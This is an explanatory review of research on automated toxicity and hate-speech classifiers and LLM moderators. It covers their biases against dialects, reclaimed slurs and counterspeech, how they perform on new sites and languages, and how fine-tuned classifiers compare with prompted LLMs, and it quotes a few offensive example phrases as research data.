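|---|---|---|
| Plain hatred | I hate immigrants | hateful |
| Negation | I don't hate immigrants | not hateful |
| Quoted abuse | Nobody should say "I hate immigrants" | not hateful |

All three contain "hate immigrants", so a classifier that relies on the phrase will flag them all. The third is also counterspeech, in which someone challenges hatred, often by repeating part of it. A site that removes such comments silences the people who object to the abuse.

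Röttger and colleagues tested two commercial services and transformer-based research models, and found serious weaknesses in all of them. Perspective failed fewer tests than the research models, but it had trouble with counterspeech, negation and reclaimed slurs, according to a summary by Hartmann and colleagues.

HateCheck shows whether a classifier can handle negation, and the 2025 audit gives a rough idea of how often that matters in practice. Two of the audit's researchers read 928 false alarms from ToxiGen and HateXplain and used the Shapley values to judge what had caused each one. They attributed 6–9% of each service's false alarms to counterspeech and 0–5% to negation. These shares depend on how common such comments are in the two datasets, and would be higher on a forum where people often argue about racism.

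*Checking HateCheck* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2022) found that training classifiers on HateCheck's own cases mainly helped with other tests of the same class, while performance on ordinary hate speech data fell. The classifiers had adapted too closely to the style of the test cases.

### African American English

African American English (AAE) is a dialect used by many African Americans and some other people. Some of its everyday expressions contain words that outsiders take for swearing. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 0.95. In AAE, the sentence means the same as "I saw him yesterday", which scored 0.06.

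Sap and colleagues looked for the source of this bias in the tweets collected by Davidson and colleagues and by Founta and colleagues. They used a program trained on census data about race and 60 million tweets with known locations to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in AAE. In the Davidson dataset, this estimate correlated with the "offensive" label at 0.42, but its correlation with the "hate speech" label was slightly negative (−0.06), so the annotators seem to have found tweets likely to be in AAE crude rather than hateful. In the Founta dataset, the estimate correlated with the "abusive" label at 0.35.

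The researchers then trained a recurrent network on each dataset and measured how often it gave these labels to tweets that the annotators had not labelled that way.

| Training data | Wrong label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Founta and colleagues | abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

Overall accuracy hides the problem. On Davidson and colleagues' data, it was higher for AAE (94.3%) than for white-aligned English (87.5%), presumably because annotators labelled most of the AAE tweets offensive and the classifier did the same. The false-positive rates in the table are also accurate only if the labels are correct. If annotators misread some harmless AAE tweets as offensive, flagging those tweets counts as correct, and the true rates are higher.

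The bias carried over to new tweets. In a collection of 56 million, the classifier trained on Davidson and colleagues' data gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned ones. In a second collection, whose users had reported their own race, the averages were 20.0% for African Americans and 13.5% for white people. Sap and colleagues assume, without testing it, that tweets in one dialect are on average no more toxic than tweets in another. They acknowledge that a test would require a deep understanding of what each community considers rude. Similar problems occur outside toxicity detection. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) cites earlier work in which widely used language identification programs were more likely to mistake AAE for something other than English.

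Annotators judged the tweets differently when prompted to think about dialect or race. Sap and colleagues collected new labels for 1,351 tweets from three sets of crowd workers. One set saw only the tweet, one was also told its likely dialect, and one was asked to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

| Question | Tweet only | With dialect | With race |
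|---|---|---|---|
| Could it offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does it offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information made the workers significantly less likely to think that a tweet could offend someone. Only the instruction about race significantly changed whether they were offended themselves. About 75% of the workers were white, and some may have given milder answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment shows that labels depend on what annotators know about the author, but not which set of labels is right. One of van Aken and colleagues' examples of missed toxicity, "fucc nicca yu pose to be pullin up", could be banter that annotators misread because they lacked such information.

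Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw did not document who Perspective's annotators were. Researchers outside Jigsaw can therefore measure Perspective's excess flags on AAE but cannot tell whether they come from the annotators, their instructions or the choice of comments.

### Reclaimed slurs

A slur may be insulting from a stranger but affectionate between members of the group it once targeted. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) examines how this affects automated toxicity scores. It draws on linguistic research into "mock impoliteness", the friendly exchange of insults that some LGBTQ people use to cope with hostility. A tool that doesn't account for this purpose scores the banter as toxic, so a site using it to protect LGBTQ people could silence them.

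In the 2025 audit, reclaimed slurs accounted for 10% of the false alarms from OpenAI's service, 6% of Amazon's, 4% of Microsoft's, and none of Google's or Perspective's. Perspective may still handle reclaimed slurs badly, because the researchers put 23% of its false alarms in a separate category for slurs. Readers and classifiers often can't tell from the text alone whether the writer belongs to the group the slur targets.

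Newer systems also differ in how they treat slurs. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025) compares seven systems, including Perspective and several LLMs, on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. Some sentences combine a slur with praise, in the form "All [slur] are great people". According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service still treated the slur as harmful, while other systems gave more weight to the positive sentiment. Neither approach is clearly right, because a compliment that contains a slur can still offend if it comes from an outsider, and the test sentences have no speaker.

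### Names of people

A person's name can also affect the score. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) tested a toxicity classifier on "I hate" followed by different names. The toxicity score was 0.90 for Justin Timberlake, 0.80 for Katy Perry, 0.74 for Taylor Swift and 0.69 for Rihanna. If a name often appears in hostile comments, the classifier can learn to treat the name as a sign of hostility.

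To test this on real text, the researchers took 1,000 comments from each of four collections, including Reddit and Facebook. Each comment contained "he", "she" or a similar pronoun, which they replaced with the names of controversial public figures. The gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring name averaged just over 0.10 per comment. Compared with the pronoun, some names raised scores by more than 0.03 on average, and others lowered them by almost 0.02. Politicians and actors tended to score higher than musicians and athletes.

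Small changes matter when a score is near the threshold. For each name, Prabhakaran and colleagues compared the set of comments flagged with the pronoun, A, with the set flagged with the name, B, using the Jaccard distance:

distance = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If the classifier flags ten comments with the pronoun and eleven with the name, and nine comments are in both sets, then it flags twelve different comments at least once, and the distance is 1 − 9/12, or 0.25. In the study, the average distance was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. The study deliberately used controversial names, so ordinary names would probably have less effect.

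A classifier shouldn't ignore names altogether. Prabhakaran and colleagues say that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi", for example, should get different scores. For other comments, they suggest averaging the scores over several names, which needs no retraining.

### Polite and coded hostility

A classifier that relies on hostile words tends to miss hostility expressed without them. One ToxiGen statement claims that people's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin. It is plainly racist, but contains no slur and names no group. Altered spelling can hide even an explicit insult from a classifier.

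For the 2025 audit, Hartmann and colleagues tested the services in 2024 on Civil Comments, HateXplain, ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), a collection of posts that often express prejudice by implication. Each cell of the table gives the share of harmless texts that a service flagged, followed by the share of hateful or toxic texts that it missed.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
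|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% | 1% / 75% |
| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% | 6% / 33% |
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% | 7% / 52% |
| Microsoft | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% | 16% / 64% |
| Google Cloud | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% | 39% / 36% |

False alarms are most common on HateXplain, where much of the hatred is explicit, while most services miss far more on SBIC and ToxiGen. Some of Perspective's false alarms on HateXplain may be posts that are rude but not hateful, which it is meant to flag. Its good result on Civil Comments is less surprising because Jigsaw also produced those labels. OpenAI's 33% miss rate on ToxiGen is doubtful. The paper reports an accuracy of 70.3% on the same data, half of which is toxic, which would mean OpenAI's service missed about 54% of the toxic text.

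For Civil Comments and ToxiGen, Hartmann and colleagues used only texts on which all annotators agreed, so the services would probably do worse on disputed ones. The providers may also have changed their models since 2024.

The researchers then read 1,086 of the missed texts from HateXplain and ToxiGen. They classed 19–28% of each service's misses as implicit hate. In another 8–15%, the writer referred to the target group by an unusual name that the service did not recognise. Positive words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" lowered the score in 4–9%. The researchers judged that 7–12% of the texts were not hateful after all.

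Coded hostility also remains a problem for classifiers. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) tests classifiers on comments from fans of otome games, which are interactive romance stories. The classifiers missed toxic comments that were disguised or depended on knowledge of the fans' culture, and insider slang made it hard to identify the target.

A lower threshold would catch more of this hostility, but it would also flag more non-hateful posts. Perspective's ROC AUC on ToxiGen was 0.829, so it usually gave hateful statements higher scores than harmless ones, even though three-quarters of the hateful ones fell below the threshold. In HateXplain, Perspective already flagged 42% of the non-hateful posts.

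## Do classifiers still work on comments from other places and times?

Researchers usually train a classifier on most of a dataset and test it on the rest. The test comments then come from the same site and period as the training comments, and the same annotators labelled both. A cross-dataset test uses comments from a different dataset, which is closer to how people use classifiers in practice. Scores usually fall, for one or more of three reasons. The new comments may contain different words, such as local slang or the vocabulary of another subject. Toxic comments may be rarer or more common than in the training data. The new annotators may also have used a different definition of toxicity, in which case a classifier that perfectly imitated the old annotators would still score badly.

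### Testing on another dataset

*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) merged the labels in each of six datasets into "abusive" and "not abusive", then trained the same simple fastText classifier on each dataset and tested it on the other five. *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) rebuilt two neural networks that other teams had trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, and tested them on a 2019 contest's tweets about women and immigrants. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, 2020) fine-tuned BERT on the Wikipedia toxicity labels and tested it on tweets.

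All three studies report macro F1. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro F1 averages it over the labels, so the harmless and abusive labels count equally. A program that labeled every comment in the 2018 Kaggle data harmless would score about 47 out of 100.

| Study | Training data | Other test data | F1 at home | F1 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiegand and colleagues | Kaggle 2018 | Founta and colleagues | 88.2 | 85.8 |
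| Wiegand and colleagues | Kaggle 2018 | Waseem and Hovy | 88.2 | 60.3 |
| Wiegand and colleagues | Waseem and Hovy | Kaggle 2018 | 80.5 | 61.2 |
| Arango and colleagues, first network | Waseem and Hovy | 2019 contest | 73.1 | 47.5 |
| Arango and colleagues, second network | Waseem and Hovy | 2019 contest | 79.6 | 47.2 |
| Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko | Wikipedia toxicity | Founta and colleagues, Waseem and Hovy | 89 | 90 |

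Moving a classifier to another site does not always lower its score much. The one trained on Wikipedia comments lost only 2.4 points on Founta and colleagues' tweets. In both datasets, about three-quarters of the abusive comments contain a word from a list of abusive words, and these words mean much the same on both sites. In Waseem and Hovy's data the share is 44%, and classifiers did poorly when moved to or from it. The score of 90 in the last row is an average that includes some very poor results on particular kinds of abuse.

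### Football commentators and prolific authors

Wiegand and colleagues' classifier scored 80.5 when trained and tested on Waseem and Hovy's dataset, which puzzled them because much of the abuse in it contains no abusive words and should be hard to detect. They found the explanation by listing the words most strongly associated with abusive tweets. In Founta and colleagues' data, the top ten were nearly all slurs and swear words. In Waseem and Hovy's, the top ten included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport", because the search used to collect the tweets had turned up many sexist tweets about women commenting on football and few harmless tweets about the game.

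To test the effect, Wiegand and colleagues collected 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive, so at least 13 in 14 of its flags were wrong. When the researchers removed 25 such topic words from the original dataset, the classifier's score on that dataset fell from 80.5 to 74.7. Removing the 17 search terms that Waseem and Hovy had used instead lowered the score to 76.3.

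The same dataset also takes most of its hateful tweets from three accounts. One wrote 99% of the racist tweets, and the other two wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones, so a classifier can do well by learning how three people write. Arango and colleagues calculated that a program would have an F1 of 87% if it only recognised the most prolific racist author and the most prolific sexist author, and called everyone else harmless.

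The two networks that Arango and colleagues rebuilt had originally scored 93% and 94%, partly because of mistakes in the testing. One team had used the test tweets when calculating its word vectors. The other had made extra copies of the hateful tweets before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet ended up in both the training and test sets. Correcting these mistakes lowered the scores to the 73.1 and 79.6 in the table. When Arango and colleagues also made sure that no author appeared in both sets, the scores fell to 43.9 and 34.9.

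They then tried to fix the training data by keeping at most 250 tweets per author for each label and adding hateful tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset. On the 2019 contest data, the F1 for hateful tweets alone rose from about 21% to 53% for one network and 62% for the other. This improvement is less impressive than it looks because 42% of the contest's tweets are hateful, so a program that flagged every tweet would have an F1 of 59%. The retrained networks flagged 58% and 68% of the harmless tweets. The changes had also raised the hateful share of the training data from 32% to 42%, which by itself would tend to make the networks flag more tweets. Limiting the number of tweets per author is sensible, but this experiment does not show how much it helps.

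### Which Wikipedia comments are useful elsewhere?

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko asked which parts of the Wikipedia data help a classifier learn about toxicity in general and which are only about Wikipedia. They used a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur in the same comments, without using the labels. It found 20 topics. The researchers read the ten most typical words of each topic and sorted the topics into three groups.

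| Group of topics | Typical words | Share of all comments | Share of toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | think, want, time, life | 26% | 48% |
| Insults, conflict and identity | stupid, attack, gay, islam | 20% | 34% |
| Writing and editing Wikipedia | article, source, delete, link | 54% | 18% |

More than half of the comments are about running an encyclopedia, and very few of those are toxic. A classifier can therefore learn that words like "article" and "source" are signs of a harmless comment, which doesn't help on Twitter. BERT trained only on comments about these topics labelled many harmless tweets toxic, presumably because the tweets were unlike the harmless comments in its training data.

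The next table compares BERT trained on the full data with BERT trained without the comments on editing topics. Each figure is the share of tweets that BERT classified correctly.

| Tweets | Full Wikipedia data | Without harmless editing comments | Without any editing comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive (Founta and colleagues) | 94% | 96% | 95% |
| Hateful (Founta and colleagues) | 62% | 67% | 65% |
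| Sexist (Waseem and Hovy) | 26% | 30% | 28% |
| Racist (Waseem and Hovy) | 35% | 40% | 32% |
| Harmless (Founta and colleagues) | 96% | 97% | 97% |

Leaving out the harmless editing comments improved every row, whereas most changes to the training data reduce one kind of error and increase the other. For example, when Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko used equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, BERT found more of the toxic tweets but flagged more harmless ones. Macro F1 barely changed, from 0.899 to 0.896, so it did not reflect this trade-off. Enlarging a balanced training set from 10,000 to 30,000 comments made no difference.

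Dropping all the editing comments, 54% of the data, also left BERT's F1 on Wikipedia unchanged at 0.89. Finding topics needs no labels, so a team could drop such comments before paying annotators to label them. But the gains on Twitter were only a few points, and BERT still missed 70% of the sexist tweets. The overall score was high because 72% of the toxic test tweets came from the "abusive" class, which BERT detected well.

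The ability to detect explicit insults seems to be what carries over from Wikipedia to Twitter. BERT flagged all the abusive, sexist and racist tweets in the topic model's most obscene topic, and 99% of the hateful ones. It also flagged about three-quarters of the few harmless tweets in that topic, the familiar mistake of treating friendly swearing as toxic.

### One label, several meanings

Some of the missed sexist and racist tweets may not be toxic by the standard of the Wikipedia labels. Waseem and Hovy's criteria for hate speech include criticising a minority without a well-founded argument and supporting certain hashtags, such as #BanIslam. A politely worded tweet can meet these criteria without being rude enough for Wikipedia's annotators to call it toxic.

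Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared the labels of six datasets. They averaged the word vectors in each message, averaged the results for each label, and measured how close the labels' averages were. "Hate speech" in Davidson and colleagues' data was close to "identity hate" in the Kaggle data but farther from hate speech in Waseem and Hovy's. "Toxic" in the Kaggle data was not close to "aggression" in a Facebook dataset, although both are meant as general terms for hostile language. The method measures vocabulary, so two datasets that use the same definition could still look different if their comments are about different subjects.

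Fortuna and colleagues also ran Perspective on the six datasets and found that its F1 for hate speech varied widely. It was higher on Davidson and colleagues' tweets than on the 2019 contest's, and lower still on the Kaggle comments. They take this to confirm that each dataset has its own kind of hate speech. But how common hate speech is in each dataset probably explains much of the variation. They tested each label against the harmless messages from the same dataset. Davidson and colleagues' data has about three harmless tweets for each hateful one, while the Kaggle data has about 95 harmless comments for each case of identity hate. That difference alone would lower Perspective's precision, and so its F1, on the Kaggle data.

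### A random day on Twitter

Cross-dataset tests still use collections in which researchers have raised the share of abuse. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses random samples of all tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. It includes 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where Twitter users mostly write in English. Three trained annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and on average 0.7% were hateful.

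They measured classifiers by average precision, which is the area under the curve of precision against recall. To calculate it, one ranks the posts by score and averages the precision at each hateful post. If the only hateful posts rank second and fifth, the precisions are 1/2 and 2/5, so the average precision is 45%. A random ranking gives an average precision roughly equal to the share of posts that are hateful.

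Across all models and samples, average precision was 9.4% on the random tweets, compared with 40% on academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck's test cases. The score on random tweets is far better than the 0.7% expected from guessing, but too low for automatic removal. No classifier had both precision and recall above 50% on any sample.

Part of the drop from 40% to 9.4% would happen even if the classifiers ranked posts equally well in both settings. In the example above, one harmless post outranks the first hateful post and three outrank the second. With ten times as many harmless posts and the same spread of scores, ten would outrank the first and thirty would outrank the second. The hateful posts would rank 11th and 32nd, and the average precision would fall from 45% to 8%.

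Definitions and wording also affect the results. Among the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample, 32% on average were offensive but not hateful, and offensive tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones. Other high-scoring tweets quoted or criticised hate speech. The best classifiers tended to miss hatred aimed at political groups, which made up as much as 66% of hate in the German sample but is less common in academic datasets. Tonneau and colleagues count "Greens are vermin" as hate speech. Many other definitions cover attacks on religion and ethnicity but not on party membership, so some of these misses may reflect different definitions.

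The table compares the average precision of Perspective with that of the best open classifier Tonneau and colleagues found for each language. They used Perspective's "identity attack" score, which is closer to hate speech than its toxicity score.

| Language | Perspective, academic datasets | Perspective, random tweets | Best open classifier, random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58.9% | 10.1% | 9.0% |
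| French | 40.1% | 37.7% | 16.0% |
| German | 53.6% | 18.8% | 19.3% |
| Spanish | 50.9% | 34.1% | 11.6% |
| Portuguese | 30.9% | 14.5% | 3.1% |
| Arabic | 18.7% | 10.2% | 5.8% |
| Indonesian | 65.5% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Turkish (not supported by Perspective) | 31.4% | 6.5% | 1.9% |

Perspective beat the open classifiers in every language except German, where the two were nearly equal. Tonneau and colleagues think Perspective did better because Jigsaw designed it for real traffic, whereas academic teams design classifiers to do well on particular datasets. In Nigeria, however, an open classifier scored 30.9% and Perspective scored 8.6%. The open classifier had the advantage of being trained on Nigerian tweets, using a definition that partly matched the one in the test.

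Human review can make up for low precision, but moderators would have to read many tweets to find most of the hateful ones. If they read the highest-scoring 1% of tweets, they would find only 20–40% of the hateful ones in most samples. Reading the highest-scoring 10% would find 70–90% in most samples, but only 40% in Turkish. In English, 10% of one day's tweets is 5.1 million.

Hartmann and colleagues report that Gervais and colleagues (2025) compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. The best F1 at any threshold was only 0.33, which is what a classifier gets if, for instance, its precision and recall are both 33%. Perspective scores toxicity, which is defined differently from political incivility, and politicians may also insult their opponents in more formal words than people use in comment sections.

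### Other languages

A classifier can score similar text as more toxic in one language than in another. In *Toxic Bias* (2023), Nogara and colleagues compared Perspective's scores for Twitter conversations and random Wikipedia summaries in several languages. German text consistently scored higher than text in the other languages. The Wikipedia summaries are the stronger evidence of bias, because German tweets might really be ruder, but there is no obvious reason for German Wikipedia summaries to be. A site that uses one threshold for all languages would flag too many German comments, and researchers comparing countries could wrongly conclude that Germans are more hostile.

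If all German scores are too high by a similar amount, their order is still useful and a higher threshold for German would fix the problem. Changing the threshold doesn't help when the classifier fails to recognise an insult. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ghosh and colleagues in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A threshold low enough to catch the Hindi word would flag many harmless comments. Jigsaw introduced its multilingual model at the end of 2021, so the later service may have done better.

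Tonneau and colleagues found that the best classifier for each language had an average precision of 23.1% across the five European languages and 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. But English scored no higher than Arabic or Indonesian, despite having by far the most training data. The English figure is imprecise because only about 0.4% of the English tweets, or roughly 80, were hateful.

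Tonneau and colleagues suggest that the choice of training data matters more than the amount. For each language or country, they compared the groups that academic datasets focus on with the groups that hateful tweets targeted. The best classifier performed better where the two matched more closely (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data had no significant correlation with performance. Twelve samples are too few to prove that more data would be useless, but the result is a reason to check which groups a dataset covers before adding to it.

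### New words and local norms

The Wikipedia comments end in 2015 and the Civil Comments in 2017, so neither set contains slurs coined later or quarrels about Covid-19. Hartmann and colleagues say that changing slurs and coded language justified retraining Perspective, although Jigsaw's failure to announce each update caused other problems. It is less clear how quickly an unchanged classifier gets worse, because the cross-dataset studies change the site, subject and year together. A better test would train a classifier on one site's older comments and test it on that site's newer ones, with the same instructions to annotators.

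The share of toxic comments on a site can change within days. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, the study of romance-game fans, followed posts on Reddit and the Chinese network Weibo for 17 months. In August 2024 a rapper released a song mocking the players. Within 72 hours, the share of toxic posts on Weibo rose to 37%, compared with an average of 22% in the general otome community. Both figures are estimates from the study's own classifier. Because an event like this changes the prevalence of toxic comments and can bring in new insults, a threshold chosen a month earlier may no longer suit the site.

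The fans also have their own slang and sense of what is acceptable. Two annotators who had played such games for more than six years labelled 4,308 posts from these and general gaming communities. They used Perspective's definition of toxicity, but did not count swearing about a game as toxic unless the writer attacked a person, group or character. Perspective's F1 was 0.45 on Weibo and 0.30 on Reddit, even though the researchers had chosen the thresholds that worked best on these same posts (0.28 and 0.20). A site using a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9 would have missed far more toxic posts.

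About 40% of the distinct toxic expressions on Weibo involved slang, abbreviations or substituted characters, compared with 23% on Reddit, so unfamiliar words are a likely cause of the misses. The extra rule about swearing could explain some of the false alarms.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

A change in prevalence alone is the easiest problem to correct. It affects precision but not ROC AUC, so a site can correct for it with a new threshold, chosen on a labelled random sample of its own comments. A researcher who wants to know how common toxicity is can correct the count. The flagged share is recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence), which rearranges to

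prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

If a classifier with a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 3% flags 5% of comments, the estimated prevalence of toxic comments is 0.02/0.57, or 3.5%. When toxicity is rare, a small error in the false-positive rate can change this estimate a lot. If the false-positive rate on the new site is really 4%, the estimate falls to 1.8%. Researchers therefore have to measure recall and the false-positive rate on the new site instead of copying them from a benchmark.

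A large fall in ROC AUC suggests that the words commenters use or the definition of toxicity has changed. To find out which, a team can ask people to relabel the apparent errors using the original definition. If their labels match the classifier's output, the two datasets were labeled using different definitions; otherwise, the classifier has misclassified the comments.

A team can help a classifier learn a new site's vocabulary by adding labelled comments from that site or by continuing pre-training on its unlabelled text. Adding more comments like those already in the training set is unlikely to help much. Leaving out topics specific to the old site and limiting the number of comments per author make the classifier less likely to learn the wrong cues. Wiegand and colleagues also suggest adding random tweets that contain misleading words such as "football", much as Dixon and colleagues added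 harmless passages containing "gay".

When a dataset's definition of toxicity differs from the team's, the team has to find training data whose written definition matches its own, or label new data. A classifier trained to find rudeness will not learn to find politely worded racism from a new threshold or from more examples of rudeness. Fortuna and colleagues recommend that dataset makers define each category precisely and reuse existing categories where they can, which would make matching data easier to find.

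Most of these checks need labelled comments from the new site, and random samples contain few toxic ones. At the average rate in HateDay, 1,000 random tweets would include about seven hateful ones, too few for a useful estimate of recall. Even the 20,000 tweets from Kenya included only 31 hateful ones. One way to reduce the labelling needed is to sample a larger fraction of the high-scoring comments than of the rest, then weight the results to match the whole site. The sample of low-scoring comments still needs to be reasonably large, because they include the toxic comments the classifier missed.

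## Do large language models judge toxicity better?

An LLM can follow rules given in its prompt instead of learning them from labelled comments. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) gives a short example for Reddit, where each community, or subreddit, has its own rules. The prompt contains the subreddit's rules, the instruction "Classify if the following text is prohibited" and the comment. The model must begin its answer with "unsafe" or "safe".

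An LLM can also give a score. It produces text one small piece at a time, and at each step it calculates the probability of every piece in its vocabulary. If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.3 and "safe" 0.6, the score is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6), or 0.33. Some commercial services don't reveal these probabilities, so users ask the LLM for a rating instead, such as one from 0 to 100.

A prompted LLM's toxicity judgments depend on the written definition and on how the model has learned to interpret words such as "disrespectful". A team still needs labelled comments to test the results, but far fewer than it would need for training.

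### Models that take a written rule

Guard models are LLMs trained further for moderation. Meta's Llama Guard takes a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, and outputs "safe" or "unsafe", along with any category violated. Google's ShieldGemma takes a guideline and outputs "yes" or "no", and the probability of "yes" serves as a score. The developers built both mainly to check users' messages to chatbots and the chatbots' replies, so a comment section is a somewhat different setting.

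*Policy Over Purpose* (2026) compares how moderation models and general-purpose models judge reclaimed slurs. Agreement with human judgements was low across the models, and how a model represented its policy mattered more than whether it was built for moderation. Adding definitions to the prompt improved some judgements and worsened others. The models' responses often repeated the definition instead of addressing the social context.

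A site's rules may also conflict with what a model learned in training. *GMP* (2026) tests this with lists of permitted and forbidden behaviour. One list allows insults but forbids hatred based on nationality, so a moderator should leave up a comment that calls someone "a complete clown". An LLM trained to avoid insults has to go against that training to give the right answer.

Language models also struggle to apply ordinary community rules. PluRule, a benchmark of Reddit comments, tests whether a model can tell if a comment breaks a rule and, if so, which one. Always answering "no rule broken" scores 50.0. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 57.7. Another model, Jev-compact, scored 53.6 with all the rules in its prompt and 58.2 with a selection of rules based on similar past cases. Even then, it identified the right rule for only 29% of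 the comments that broke one.

Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2025) point out in *Asking For It* that moderators enforce rules inconsistently, which may explain some of these errors. They trained their own system, ModQ, on moderation decisions from Reddit and a similar network, Lemmy. ModQ also takes the community's full list of rules with each comment and picks the rule that fits best, so a community can change its list without retraining the model.

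### Jigsaw's 2025 competition

Jigsaw's 2025 Kaggle contest used the same kind of task. Entrants had to predict the probability that a Reddit comment broke a given rule. The prizes totalled $100,000, according to THEJOAI's *Jigsaw*, a listing of the contest. Programs had to finish within 12 hours and had no internet access, so entrants couldn't send the test comments to a commercial LLM.

The rules included bans on advertising and legal advice, and the data came with example comments for each rule. *Classifying Community Rule Violations with Transformers* (Patil, 2025) describes a simple entry that joined the rule and the comment into one text and fine-tuned DeBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT. The fine-tuned model's ROC AUC was between 0.83 and 0.89 on held-out parts of the training data.

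The next table gives the 15th-placed team's results, from *Jigsaw Agile Community Rules 15th Solution + α* (hasibirok0, Kinosuke and kfsky, 2025). The scores are probably ROC AUCs, though the slides don't name the measure.

| Model | Method | Private score | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Fine-tuned LLM | 0.914 | 278 minutes |
| Gemma2-2B | LLM fine-tuned as a classifier | 0.906 | 90 minutes |
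| DeBERTa | Fine-tuned smaller transformer | 0.901 | 38 minutes |
| E5 | Search for similar examples, no training | 0.877 | 15 minutes |
| Seven models combined | Weighted average of ranks | 0.927 | not given |

Most of these models trained on the test file while the program was running, which was presumably possible because the file included example comments known to break or follow each rule. A few examples per rule therefore largely replaced the thousands of labels used in 2018.

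Qwen scored 0.013 higher than DeBERTa but took seven times as long. The teams in first, second and sixth place also used LLMs that generate text. The contest provides good evidence for fine-tuned LLMs but little evidence about LLMs that are only prompted. Adding about 19,000 comments written by three larger LLMs to the training data raised DeBERTa's score from 0.898 to 0.901.

### Comparisons with trained classifiers

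In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) compared LLMs with fine-tuned classifiers on Civil Comments. They measured agreement with the majority label using Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). The LLMs scored between 0.10 and 0.33, depending on the model and prompt. A single human rater scored 0.43 against the other raters, and the two best classifiers scored 0.71. Both classifiers had trained on labels from this dataset, possibly including those of the test comments, which gave them a large advantage in matching its annotators' labels.

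Results on other data are mixed. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), fine-tuned BERT-type models detected toxicity slightly better than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet. *ToxiFrench* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned French transformer was competitive but behind the best LLMs, most of which overestimated toxicity. *Combating Toxic Language* (2025) compares LLMs given no examples with trained classifiers on programmers' comments about each other's code. The best LLM result in that comparison was an F1 of 0.50, well below the classifiers' scores.

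The models differ in precision and recall, as the table shows with results from three studies. *Exploring ChatGPT for Toxicity Detection in GitHub* (Mishra and Chatterjee, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on 1,597 comments and compared it with an earlier trained detector. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) gave eight LLMs the same definition of toxicity. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, the study of romance-game fans, tested both LLMs and Perspective.

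| Comments | Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | GPT-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| GitHub | Trained detector | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Anti-AI posts | GPT-5-mini | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Anti-AI posts | GPT-4o mini | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Game fans on Weibo | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Game fans on Weibo | GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Game fans on Reddit | GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Game fans on Reddit | GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.10 |

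A yes-or-no answer depends on a threshold for toxicity, and each model seems to have its own. GPT-5-mini found almost every toxic post, but half of its flags were wrong. GPT-4o missed nine in ten toxic posts on Reddit, while the smaller GPT-4o mini missed about one in five. Whether a model over-flags or under-flags can also change with the language. In *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025), GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged only 86 harmless comments but missed 962 toxic ones.

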